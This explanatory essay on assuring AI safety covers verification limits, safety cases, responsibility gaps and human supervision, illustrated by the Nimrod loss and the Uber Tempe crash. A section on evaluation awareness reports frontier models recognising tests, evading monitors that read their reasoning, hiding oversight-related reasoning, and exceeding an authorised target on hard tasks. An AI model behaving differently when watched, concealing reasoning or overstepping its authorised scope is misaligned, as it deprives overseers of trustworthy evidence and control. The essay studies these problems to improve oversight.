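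The next pedestrian may wear a different coat or crouch to tie a shoe, and each of these differences changes thousands of pixels by far more than ε. One group of problems in the competition uses realistic changes, caused by moving a camera inside a room, but the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car travelling at 45 mph covers in half a microsecond. In another group, a cut-down object detector must keep finding the same object while small disturbances alter an image of 52 by 52 pixels.

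Engineers would prefer to prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever one is in front of the car, but the proof would require a mathematical definition of which images contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write one. The semantic gap therefore limits proof as well as testing.

Researchers have tried using a second network to generate realistic variations of an image and proving that the first network handles all of them. This covers larger and more natural changes, but only those the second network can produce, and that network is also learned.

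### Has cheaper proof reached safety-critical software?

Machine-checked proofs took much less work to produce in 2026 because AI systems learned to write them. In neural network verification, the clearest documented effect of AI has been on the tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write a verifier called vibecheck over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, ahead of tools that specialist groups had developed for years. This is good evidence that AI can reduce the work of building a verifier, but vibecheck does not produce machine-checked proofs, in which a small trusted program checks every step. In the competition, a tool that reports a fault must supply an input that causes it. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the error may go unnoticed unless somebody finds a counterexample.

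There is much less public evidence that the savings have reached certified products. The aerospace company Collins has contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and it says that new learned products will need such checks to win approval. This is evidence of industry demand, but it doesn't show that a proof has been completed for an aircraft in service. Ladner and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem.

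Mathematicians usually start with an exact statement to prove, whereas safety engineers often have to work out what the statement should be. Making proofs easier to produce could therefore help most with the conventional software around a learned component, such as dose caps, interlocks and runtime monitors. For example, an engineer could prove that a car's simple controller always brakes when the clear road ahead falls to the calculated stopping distance. The proof would still depend on an assumed deceleration, which may be wrong on a wet road.

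### When a model recognises the test

General-purpose AI models are also hard to test because they may recognise that they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A dosing program that receives 48 numbers cannot tell a test from use on a ward, but a language model reads its instructions and surroundings, and artificial scenarios often contain clues. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests.

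The problem has grown since. The highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and therefore regards an unchanged score as a decline.

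The rule of three works only if the test cases resemble the cases in use. A model that can tell them apart may behave differently in tests, though recognising a test does not prove that it does. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 tests, which puts the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour at 0.3%. If it recognised 500 of them as tests, only the other 500 are direct evidence of how it behaves in situations it takes to be real, and the upper bound for those situations is 0.6%. If it recognised all 1,000, the testers have no direct evidence of how it behaves in such situations.

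OpenAI studies what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario it has been given. OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the model's output. If a model's output mentions being tested in fewer tests, it could therefore mean that the model detects tests less often or that its output leaves this reasoning out, and testers often can't tell which.

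This makes some impressive results hard to interpret. A real security incident prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, to recognise this kind of test, or both, and the score alone can't show which.

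After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation group METR (2026) concluded that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that outsiders cannot rule this out with conventional tests before release and would need deep access to a company's internal systems. More realistic tests would help, as would comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

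### What the maker did not test

Test results record what a maker knew when it released a system. Once testing has found a failure, or analysis has found a hazard, the maker can no longer call it unforeseeable. The absence of a failure is much harder to interpret, because the system may have handled a situation well or nobody may have tested that situation.

Suppose the brain scan program misses a bleed in a child. An investigator who finds only "3,000 patients, no errors" can't tell whether the maker considered children and judged the program suitable for them, or never thought about them. If the record states that the test included no children, the investigator can ask why the maker didn't exclude children from the operational design domain, whether it warned the hospital, and who at the hospital decided to scan a child anyway.

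OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training, and how one of them related to the training and to the security incident. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The details about training are more useful than this general warning, because readers can use them to see which results might reflect training on similar problems.

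Fear of lawsuits can discourage makers from listing untested conditions, just as it discourages them from listing hazards. But a competent maker of brain scan software should know that hospitals scan children, whether or not it recorded that the software was never tested on them.

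## Does a written safety case make anyone answerable?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A maker can keep quiet about untested patients more easily in a list of test results than in a safety case. To write one for the brain scan program, its maker would have to state which patients it is for, and so decide whether to include children. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries followed. England's health service now requires clinical safety cases for software, and a US bill would require safety cases for driverless vehicles.

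### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and people writing safety cases sometimes leave it out because the connection seems obvious to them. Feakins and colleagues object to one proposed safety case that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A reader can't tell why the evidence should be enough.

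Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim goes at the top and branches into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Side boxes hold assumptions and details of the setting.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool for its emergency department. The tool reads each adult's symptoms and vital signs and recommends that the person see a doctor at once or wait, and a nurse confirms or changes the recommendation. The top claim is that the tool is acceptably safe for this use. The hospital's medical director owns that claim, which means that she must be able to defend it and can withdraw the tool. Five smaller claims support it:

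| Claim | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The team has searched systematically for ways the tool could delay an urgent patient | Hazard analysis by engineers, doctors and nurses | Maker's safety engineer |
| The tool tells no more than 1 in 200 urgent patients to wait | Test on 600 urgent patients, with no misses | Maker's head of machine learning |
| Patients with dangerously low oxygen never wait, whatever the model recommends | Tests and a proof of a fixed rule | Maker's software lead |
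| Nurses have time to check each recommendation | Timed observations in the department | Hospital's head emergency nurse |
| Staff will notice if the tool gets worse | Monthly review of patients who deteriorated while waiting | Hospital's clinical safety officer |

The 1 in 200 limit in the second claim comes from the rule of three (3/600). It holds only if the 600 patients resemble this hospital's patients, and the head of machine learning has to explain why they do.

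The owner of a claim also needs some power over whether it is true. If managers can cut the number of nurses on a shift without asking the head nurse, the managers should own the fourth claim.

### What York's method and UL 4600 require

A learned component needs its own branch of the argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building that branch while developers build the component. It has six stages, and the guide illustrates the first two with a car that must detect pedestrians:

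1. Scoping: the team takes the safety requirements for the whole car and decides which of them the component must meet. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
2. Safety requirements: the team turns this into something it can measure. Each box that the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.
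3. Data management: the team specifies what the data must contain, collects it and checks it. It keeps separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. Model learning: developers create the model, test it and record their choices.
5. Verification: people with enough independence from the developers check the model against the safety requirements, using data that the developers have not used.
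6. Deployment: engineers install the model in the larger system and test the two together.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and if a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. The first two stages illustrate the semantic gap. A box of the right size in the wrong place would meet the 10% limit, so the team needs a further requirement for position. AMLAS requires the team to validate its measurable requirements against the original ones before continuing.

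*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that it produces. This is a lot of work for one component, and it still leaves much of the car's safety case unwritten. The AMLAS argument assumes that the requirements passed down to the component are correct, and whoever writes the car's safety case has to defend that assumption. The method also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it fits a pedestrian detector better than a system that learns by trial and error. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy still presents the same six stages in *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

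UL 4600 covers the whole product for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it requires the maker to write a safety case based on claims. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), included long lists of prompts, or topics for the maker to consider. A maker who leaves out a listed topic can't easily say later that nobody thought of it. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), also covers maintenance and people who interact with a vehicle without driving it. It added trucks as well (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard covers how to build and evaluate an argument but does not set a crash rate that a vehicle must achieve, so someone still has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

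### From the accident back to the decision

Traceability lets an investigator use a safety case after an accident. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, define it as the ability to track a system's design and behaviour back to requirements or decisions. During development, engineers link a hazard to a requirement, then to a test, and finally to the log that the system keeps in use. An investigator works back from the log to the hazard.

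Suppose a woman arrives at the emergency department with a severe infection. She takes beta blockers, which slow the heart, so her pulse looks normal. The triage tool recommends that she wait, the nurse agrees, and two hours later she collapses. The investigator works backwards:

1. The log shows which version of the tool was running, what data it received and what it recommended. It also shows that the nurse confirmed the recommendation after four seconds.
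2. The test report for that version shows no misses among 600 urgent patients, but does not say how many of them took beta blockers.
3. The requirement behind the test limits the overall share of urgent patients who wait. It does not mention medicines that hide signs of illness.
4. The hazard analysis does mention them. The safety engineer had listed the hazard and passed it to the head of machine learning, but nobody wrote a requirement for it.

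The hazard never led to a requirement, so the investigator can ask the head of machine learning why she did not deal with it and the safety engineer whether he checked that someone had. The investigator can also ask the head nurse about the four-second confirmation, because she claimed that her staff had time to check. Without these records, the investigator would know only that the tool was wrong and a nurse agreed with it, and the nurse would be the obvious person to blame.

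Software companies could keep such records more easily than most manufacturers, because their tools save every version of the code automatically. But Kroll and colleagues observe that the decisions behind changes to requirements end up in improvised notes, if anyone writes them down at all. Developers trace requirements carefully only where regulation is strict, as in medical devices and flight control.

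### Mapping who was responsible for what

Naming one owner for each claim is a simplification, since dozens of people may have affected whether it is true. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) introduces a type of diagram to deal with it. The diagram's basic statement is "Actor (A) is responsible for Occurrence (O)". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. A label on each link shows whether the responsibility is role, causal, legal or moral. The diagram also includes resources, such as a dataset that one actor produces and another uses.

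The analysts start with the people and systems involved in daily use and work back to those who built, supplied or regulated the product. They then check each task against a set of guide words, as in hazard analysis, to see whether it is missing, insufficient, late, duplicated or incorrect. They also check whether it belongs to the wrong actor or to one with too much to do.

Ryan and colleagues tried this on a tool they are developing. It predicts whether a person with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. A doctor sees the prediction during a consultation and can disregard it. The diagram includes the staff at many clinics who entered the training data over the years, the suppliers of the software used to build the tool, its developer, the regulators, the doctor and the patient.

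The analysis showed that someone needed to check the suppliers' software, where a bug could affect the predictions unnoticed. A less obvious problem was that the team's safeguards against a wrong prediction kept relying on the doctor, who should talk to the patient, study the tool's explanation and use clinical expertise. Each of these is sensible, but together they lengthen the consultation and make the doctor responsible for catching other people's mistakes. Ryan and colleagues warn that the doctor could become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for outputs that others created. A safety case that listed "the doctor will check" beside each hazard might look thorough, but a diagram would show that all of those checks depend on one person.

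The method has had little testing. Its support so far comes mainly from expert and peer review, and Ryan and colleagues point out that they can't ethically wait for an accident to validate it. The moral labels also depend on judgement, and another analyst could reasonably disagree with them. For example, in their diagram of the 2018 Uber crash, Ryan and colleagues treat the company as morally responsible for its weak safety culture but only causally responsible for its weak risk analysis, because its staff may have been under too much pressure to act freely.

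*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* bases moral responsibility on answerability instead of blame. A person is answerable for something if others can properly ask them to justify it. This definition suits a safety case well, because the owners of the case have already written down their reasons.

### The safety case that missed a fire

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a very hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

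The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the safety case. A team at the Ministry of Defence managed and completed it, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems listed the hazard that proved fatal, fire from the pipe, as H73 but never properly assessed it. The company left 40% of the hazards "Open", including H73, but gave the impression at handover meetings that the task was complete. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports, and the ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

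Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. He judged that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he added that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

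The Nimrod safety case failed to protect the crew, but it helped make people answerable. It recorded the status of hazard H73 and a series of approvals, so Haddon-Cave could establish who had left the hazard open, who had concealed the scale of the unfinished work and who had accepted it without checking. He criticised ten people: three at BAE Systems, three in the ministry's team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officers who had presided over years of cuts. Those answers came only after 14 deaths and an independent inquiry. A company that keeps its safety case secret and faces no such inquiry may never have to give them.

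The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, including a new structure of "duty holders" responsible for safety, as Haddon-Cave noted in a statement that December. He had also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Feakins and colleagues say the ministry rejected this proposal.

### Can a company argue against itself?

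Haddon-Cave's list of common faults includes safety cases that were "self-fulfilling prophesies", written to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find reasons why it might not be. A company that wants to sell a product has a strong incentive to write the same kind of case. GSN can make this worse, because its diagrams start from the author's desired conclusion. Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort.

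Two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, suggested that a safety case make a different top claim, that "the risks are controlled", and list where they are not yet controlled well enough. Whoever writes the case then has to report unfinished work, and an empty list would look suspicious.

Another remedy is to give each claim a challenger as well as an owner. Kroll and colleagues think safety cases are a good setting for professional sceptics, but they cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was only a procedure. A challenger needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser on the Nimrod, but it didn't read the reports. For the triage tool, a useful challenger might be an emergency doctor from another hospital who could refuse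 to approve the second claim.

Kroll and colleagues also examine disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and argue that people often knew about the hazards but failed to act because of money, deadlines or a culture that discouraged bad news. More paperwork would not have changed those incentives. They describe much of the auditing and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", and warn that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. They also say that many technical fixes, such as filters and alignment training, are based on confusing safety with better performance and end up "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers or users.

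Silicon Valley Bank's collapse shows why a written record may not be enough. The bank's risk department found in an internal test that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it collapsed.

This criticism applies more to bad safety cases than to the idea of a safety case. Kroll and colleagues call documentation a necessary part of safety work, provided that people use it to make decisions. Their most practical suggestion comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. These engineers agree with management in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate, and can delay new features once the site has used it up. Leaders can usually overrule them, but the engineers' culture deliberately makes this difficult. The hospital could do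 something similar by stating in the safety case that it will withdraw the triage tool if more than a set number of patients deteriorate while waiting. A medical director who ignored that limit would have to explain why.

### Do safety cases reduce harm?

There is little direct evidence that written safety cases make anyone answerable. Most of the support comes from long use and from the judgement of people who investigate accidents. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in GSN, according to Feakins and colleagues, but this shows only that the method is popular. Haddon-Cave, who investigated one that failed badly, still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His finding that a careful safety case would have saved the Nimrod is well informed, but it is a judgement about what would have happened in one accident.

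The evidence for newer kinds of AI documentation is no better. Kroll and colleagues report that there are many competing standards for this documentation but little research on whether it improves safety.

Serious accidents are rare, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose a fleet of aircraft has one fatal accident every ten years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. By the rule of three, the fleet would need 30 years without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Even at the lower rate, the chance of 30 such years is only about 22%. Comparing many fleets would be quicker, but organisations that write good safety cases probably differ from others in many other ways. Researchers could more easily measure intermediate effects, such as how many hazards a team fixes before release because of the safety case.

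### The dispute over frontier models

Since 2024, researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, with early proposals from Clymer and colleagues and from Buhl and colleagues. Anthropic and Google DeepMind then included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, and cites the model's failed attempts in tests as evidence. In a control argument, the developer claims that its safeguards would prevent a disaster even if the model tried to cause one.

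Feakins and colleagues, also at York, object that these proposals focus on the decision to release a finished model. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one check on those decisions. A comparable record for an AI model would cover what dangerous material the developer removed from the training data, why it chose a design that might make the model's reasoning harder to read, and what it did about problems after release. For each remaining risk, a named risk owner would decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

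The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to release decisions and said that developers could adapt it to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both this and that several of the other proposals mention earlier stages. Their own alternative is only a sketch, which uses published research in place of evidence about a real model.

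They are right, however, that timing matters. An inability argument fails as soon as a new model gains the ability, and it is weak if the model can recognise when it is being tested. The developer then has to rely on how it built and contained the model, and may find that nobody recorded why it made those decisions. McDermid and Kelly warned the Nimrod inquiry that trying to reconstruct a safety case years later is counterproductive.

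Traditional safety cases do not transfer easily to frontier models either. Lee and colleagues point out that such cases depend on precise specifications and predictable behaviour, whereas developers discover many of a frontier model's abilities only after training it. A case that starts with the design would therefore need frequent revision.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that safety cases are useful here. He thinks they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, throughout development. But the Nimrod safety case went wrong in much the way Greenblatt fears, and a company that starts its safety case after announcing a release date will find it hard to avoid the same mistake.

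Owning a claim is also harder when one company builds on another's model. If the triage tool's maker had used a language model from an outside supplier, the supplier could change it without notice, and the test results from 600 patients would no longer apply to the model the hospital was using. The head of machine learning could defend her claim only if the contract let her keep the tested version or gave her time to test a new one before it reached patients.

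## Does human supervision narrow the gap or only move the blame?

The safety case for the triage tool relied on a nurse to confirm or change each recommendation. Many makers of AI systems rely on a person in this way, for good reasons. A person can catch the system's errors and may know something the system doesn't, as when a nurse notices that a patient with normal readings is grey and sweating. After an accident, others can ask that person to explain the decision. If the person really had control and knowledge, the responsibility gap is narrower.

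The nurse who took four seconds to agree that a seriously ill woman could wait provided little real supervision. A supervisor needs time to check the system's advice, some information from other sources, and enough skill to recognise a wrong answer. They also need the authority to reject the advice and a workable alternative to it, because even a skilled nurse with plenty of time can't get a patient seen sooner if every doctor is busy.

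### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a human operator who protects a technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators were acting on misleading information when they switched off emergency cooling pumps. Newspapers blamed human error for the accident.

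The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, lacked practice in manual flying. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. It hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

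Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, partly, Elish suggests, because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. A few well-known accidents can show how operators come to be blamed unfairly, but not how often.

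*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) argues that doctors in England could absorb liability for AI advice they can't fully understand. NHS guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision. An injured patient will usually find the doctor's negligence easier to prove than a software defect, and even if the hospital pays, the doctor is still the one found at fault. Makers also have a reason to leave the final decision to doctors, because a product that only supports decisions is cheaper and quicker to bring to market.

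Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, warns that they could face allegations of negligence for rejecting good advice from AI as well as for following bad advice, according to Mondaq. Lawton and colleagues argue from the structure of English law, not from a series of court rulings, so they are warning about what could happen. Lawton, who leads work on clinical AI at a hospital trust, declares an interest as "a potential liability sink".

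### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 40 mph killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's only operator, sat behind the wheel and was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reconstructed the final seconds in its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

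| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her as an unknown object, which the system assumed was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
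| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | The wait ended, an alarm sounded and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk and needed to track them consistently to predict that they would cross.

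Uber had added the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the wait, the system would check the hazard or the operator would take over, but the operator got no alarm when the wait began. After the wait, if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to lessen the impact.

When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. The stopping-distance formula gives a rough figure of 21 metres for full braking on that road, assuming the brakes act instantly. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. Instead, it covered about 19 metres during the wait and struck her at 39 mph.

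The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

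That left Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She looked down six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she hadn't. According to Fox News, her lawyers later said that she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force.

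Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to detect. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. If a second operator had looked away as often as Vasquez did, but at unrelated times, both would have been looking away only about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34). Vasquez would also have been less likely to stream a show with a colleague in the car.

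A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the previous year and dismissed nine of them. It also trained operators to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The company knew about both hazards but had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan for dealing with them.

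The NTSB, which by law does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

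Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. She had a clear view, time to act and working brakes, and she broke a rule she knew, so she deserved some blame. But the people who removed the second operator and switched off the Volvo's automatic braking also had control, and far more time to think about their decisions. Several people could already have been asked to answer for the design, so her presence gave prosecutors a simpler case rather than filling a responsibility gap.

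Her inattention was also predictable. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and detect fewer failures when failures are rare. A company that relies on someone to watch a system that almost always works should expect that person's attention to lapse.

### How professionals respond to wrong advice

Even attentive professionals can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

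| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Hospitals shouldn't expect exactly these figures, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made almost a third of the later ones wrong.

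Advice can still do more good than harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. They then showed the physicians an AI tool's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

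The physicians did better with the tool than without it, but worse than the tool alone would have done. The study's counts imply that the tool was right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a larger difference in a trial with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources, and it outscored the physicians who had access to it.

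These results weaken the argument that a person will generally improve a system's accuracy. But written test cases contain everything the model needs, so they remove one of the main reasons for having a doctor on the ward, which is to examine the patient and ask questions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about cases where the most important fact is missing from the record.

Harm from bad advice also depends on how often the advice is bad. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. They were more accurate with AI. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists did worse with AI in 32. An accurate model does less damage through automation bias, although its rare errors may be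 harder to notice.

### Making supervision real

A common proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the system's advice. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, but still abandoned their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the tool was wrong. In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but that doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. Asking for an independent judgement first therefore does not guarantee better decisions.

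Recording the nurse's judgment before she sees the tool's advice leaves better evidence. If the triage nurse had first recorded that the woman needed a doctor, an investigator would know that the tool had changed the nurse's mind. If the nurse had recorded that the woman could wait, the tool's error might have made no difference. A hospital could also require a second nurse to see any patient about whom the first nurse and the tool disagree, so that neither simply overrules the other.

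Showing people the reasons for AI advice is a less reliable safeguard than it sounds. When the tool in Chanda and colleagues' study was wrong and the physicians thought that none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that a source did support the tool's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The difference is large, although it comes from a small number of cases. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* puts the loss of accuracy at 11.3%.

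Lawton and colleagues suggest that the system show the likely results of each treatment without recommending one. A diabetes program, for example, could predict results such as blood sugar levels and the risk of a heart attack, and the doctor and patient would weigh the options together. This would give the doctor a real decision to make and a fairer share of the responsibility for it. But Lawton and colleagues report no trial of the idea, and a wrong prediction could mislead a doctor as easily as a wrong recommendation.

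Training alone doesn't solve the problem either. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in one group's advice, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Workload limits address a more basic problem, which is that supervisors may not have time to check properly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip checks under heavy mental load. Managers can calculate whether a supervisor's job is possible. If the triage tool assesses 40 patients an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, the department needs two nurses who do nothing else. With only one, each patient gets 90 seconds at most. The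 same calculation applies to Waymo's remote staff during a blackout.

After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. It put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said that these changes began to address the problem. They are sensible responses to known causes. But Uber also made major changes to its software and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph at the same time, so we can't tell from its later record how much the new supervision helped.

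The hospital could measure whether supervision works by occasionally showing nurses deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch, with a safeguard to stop the errors from affecting patients. This might also keep nurses alert, since people detect more failures when failures happen more often. The ChatGPT trial shows that planted errors can expose overreliance, but it did not test whether seeing them regularly makes people more careful. Too many planted errors could also lead nurses to distrust good advice.

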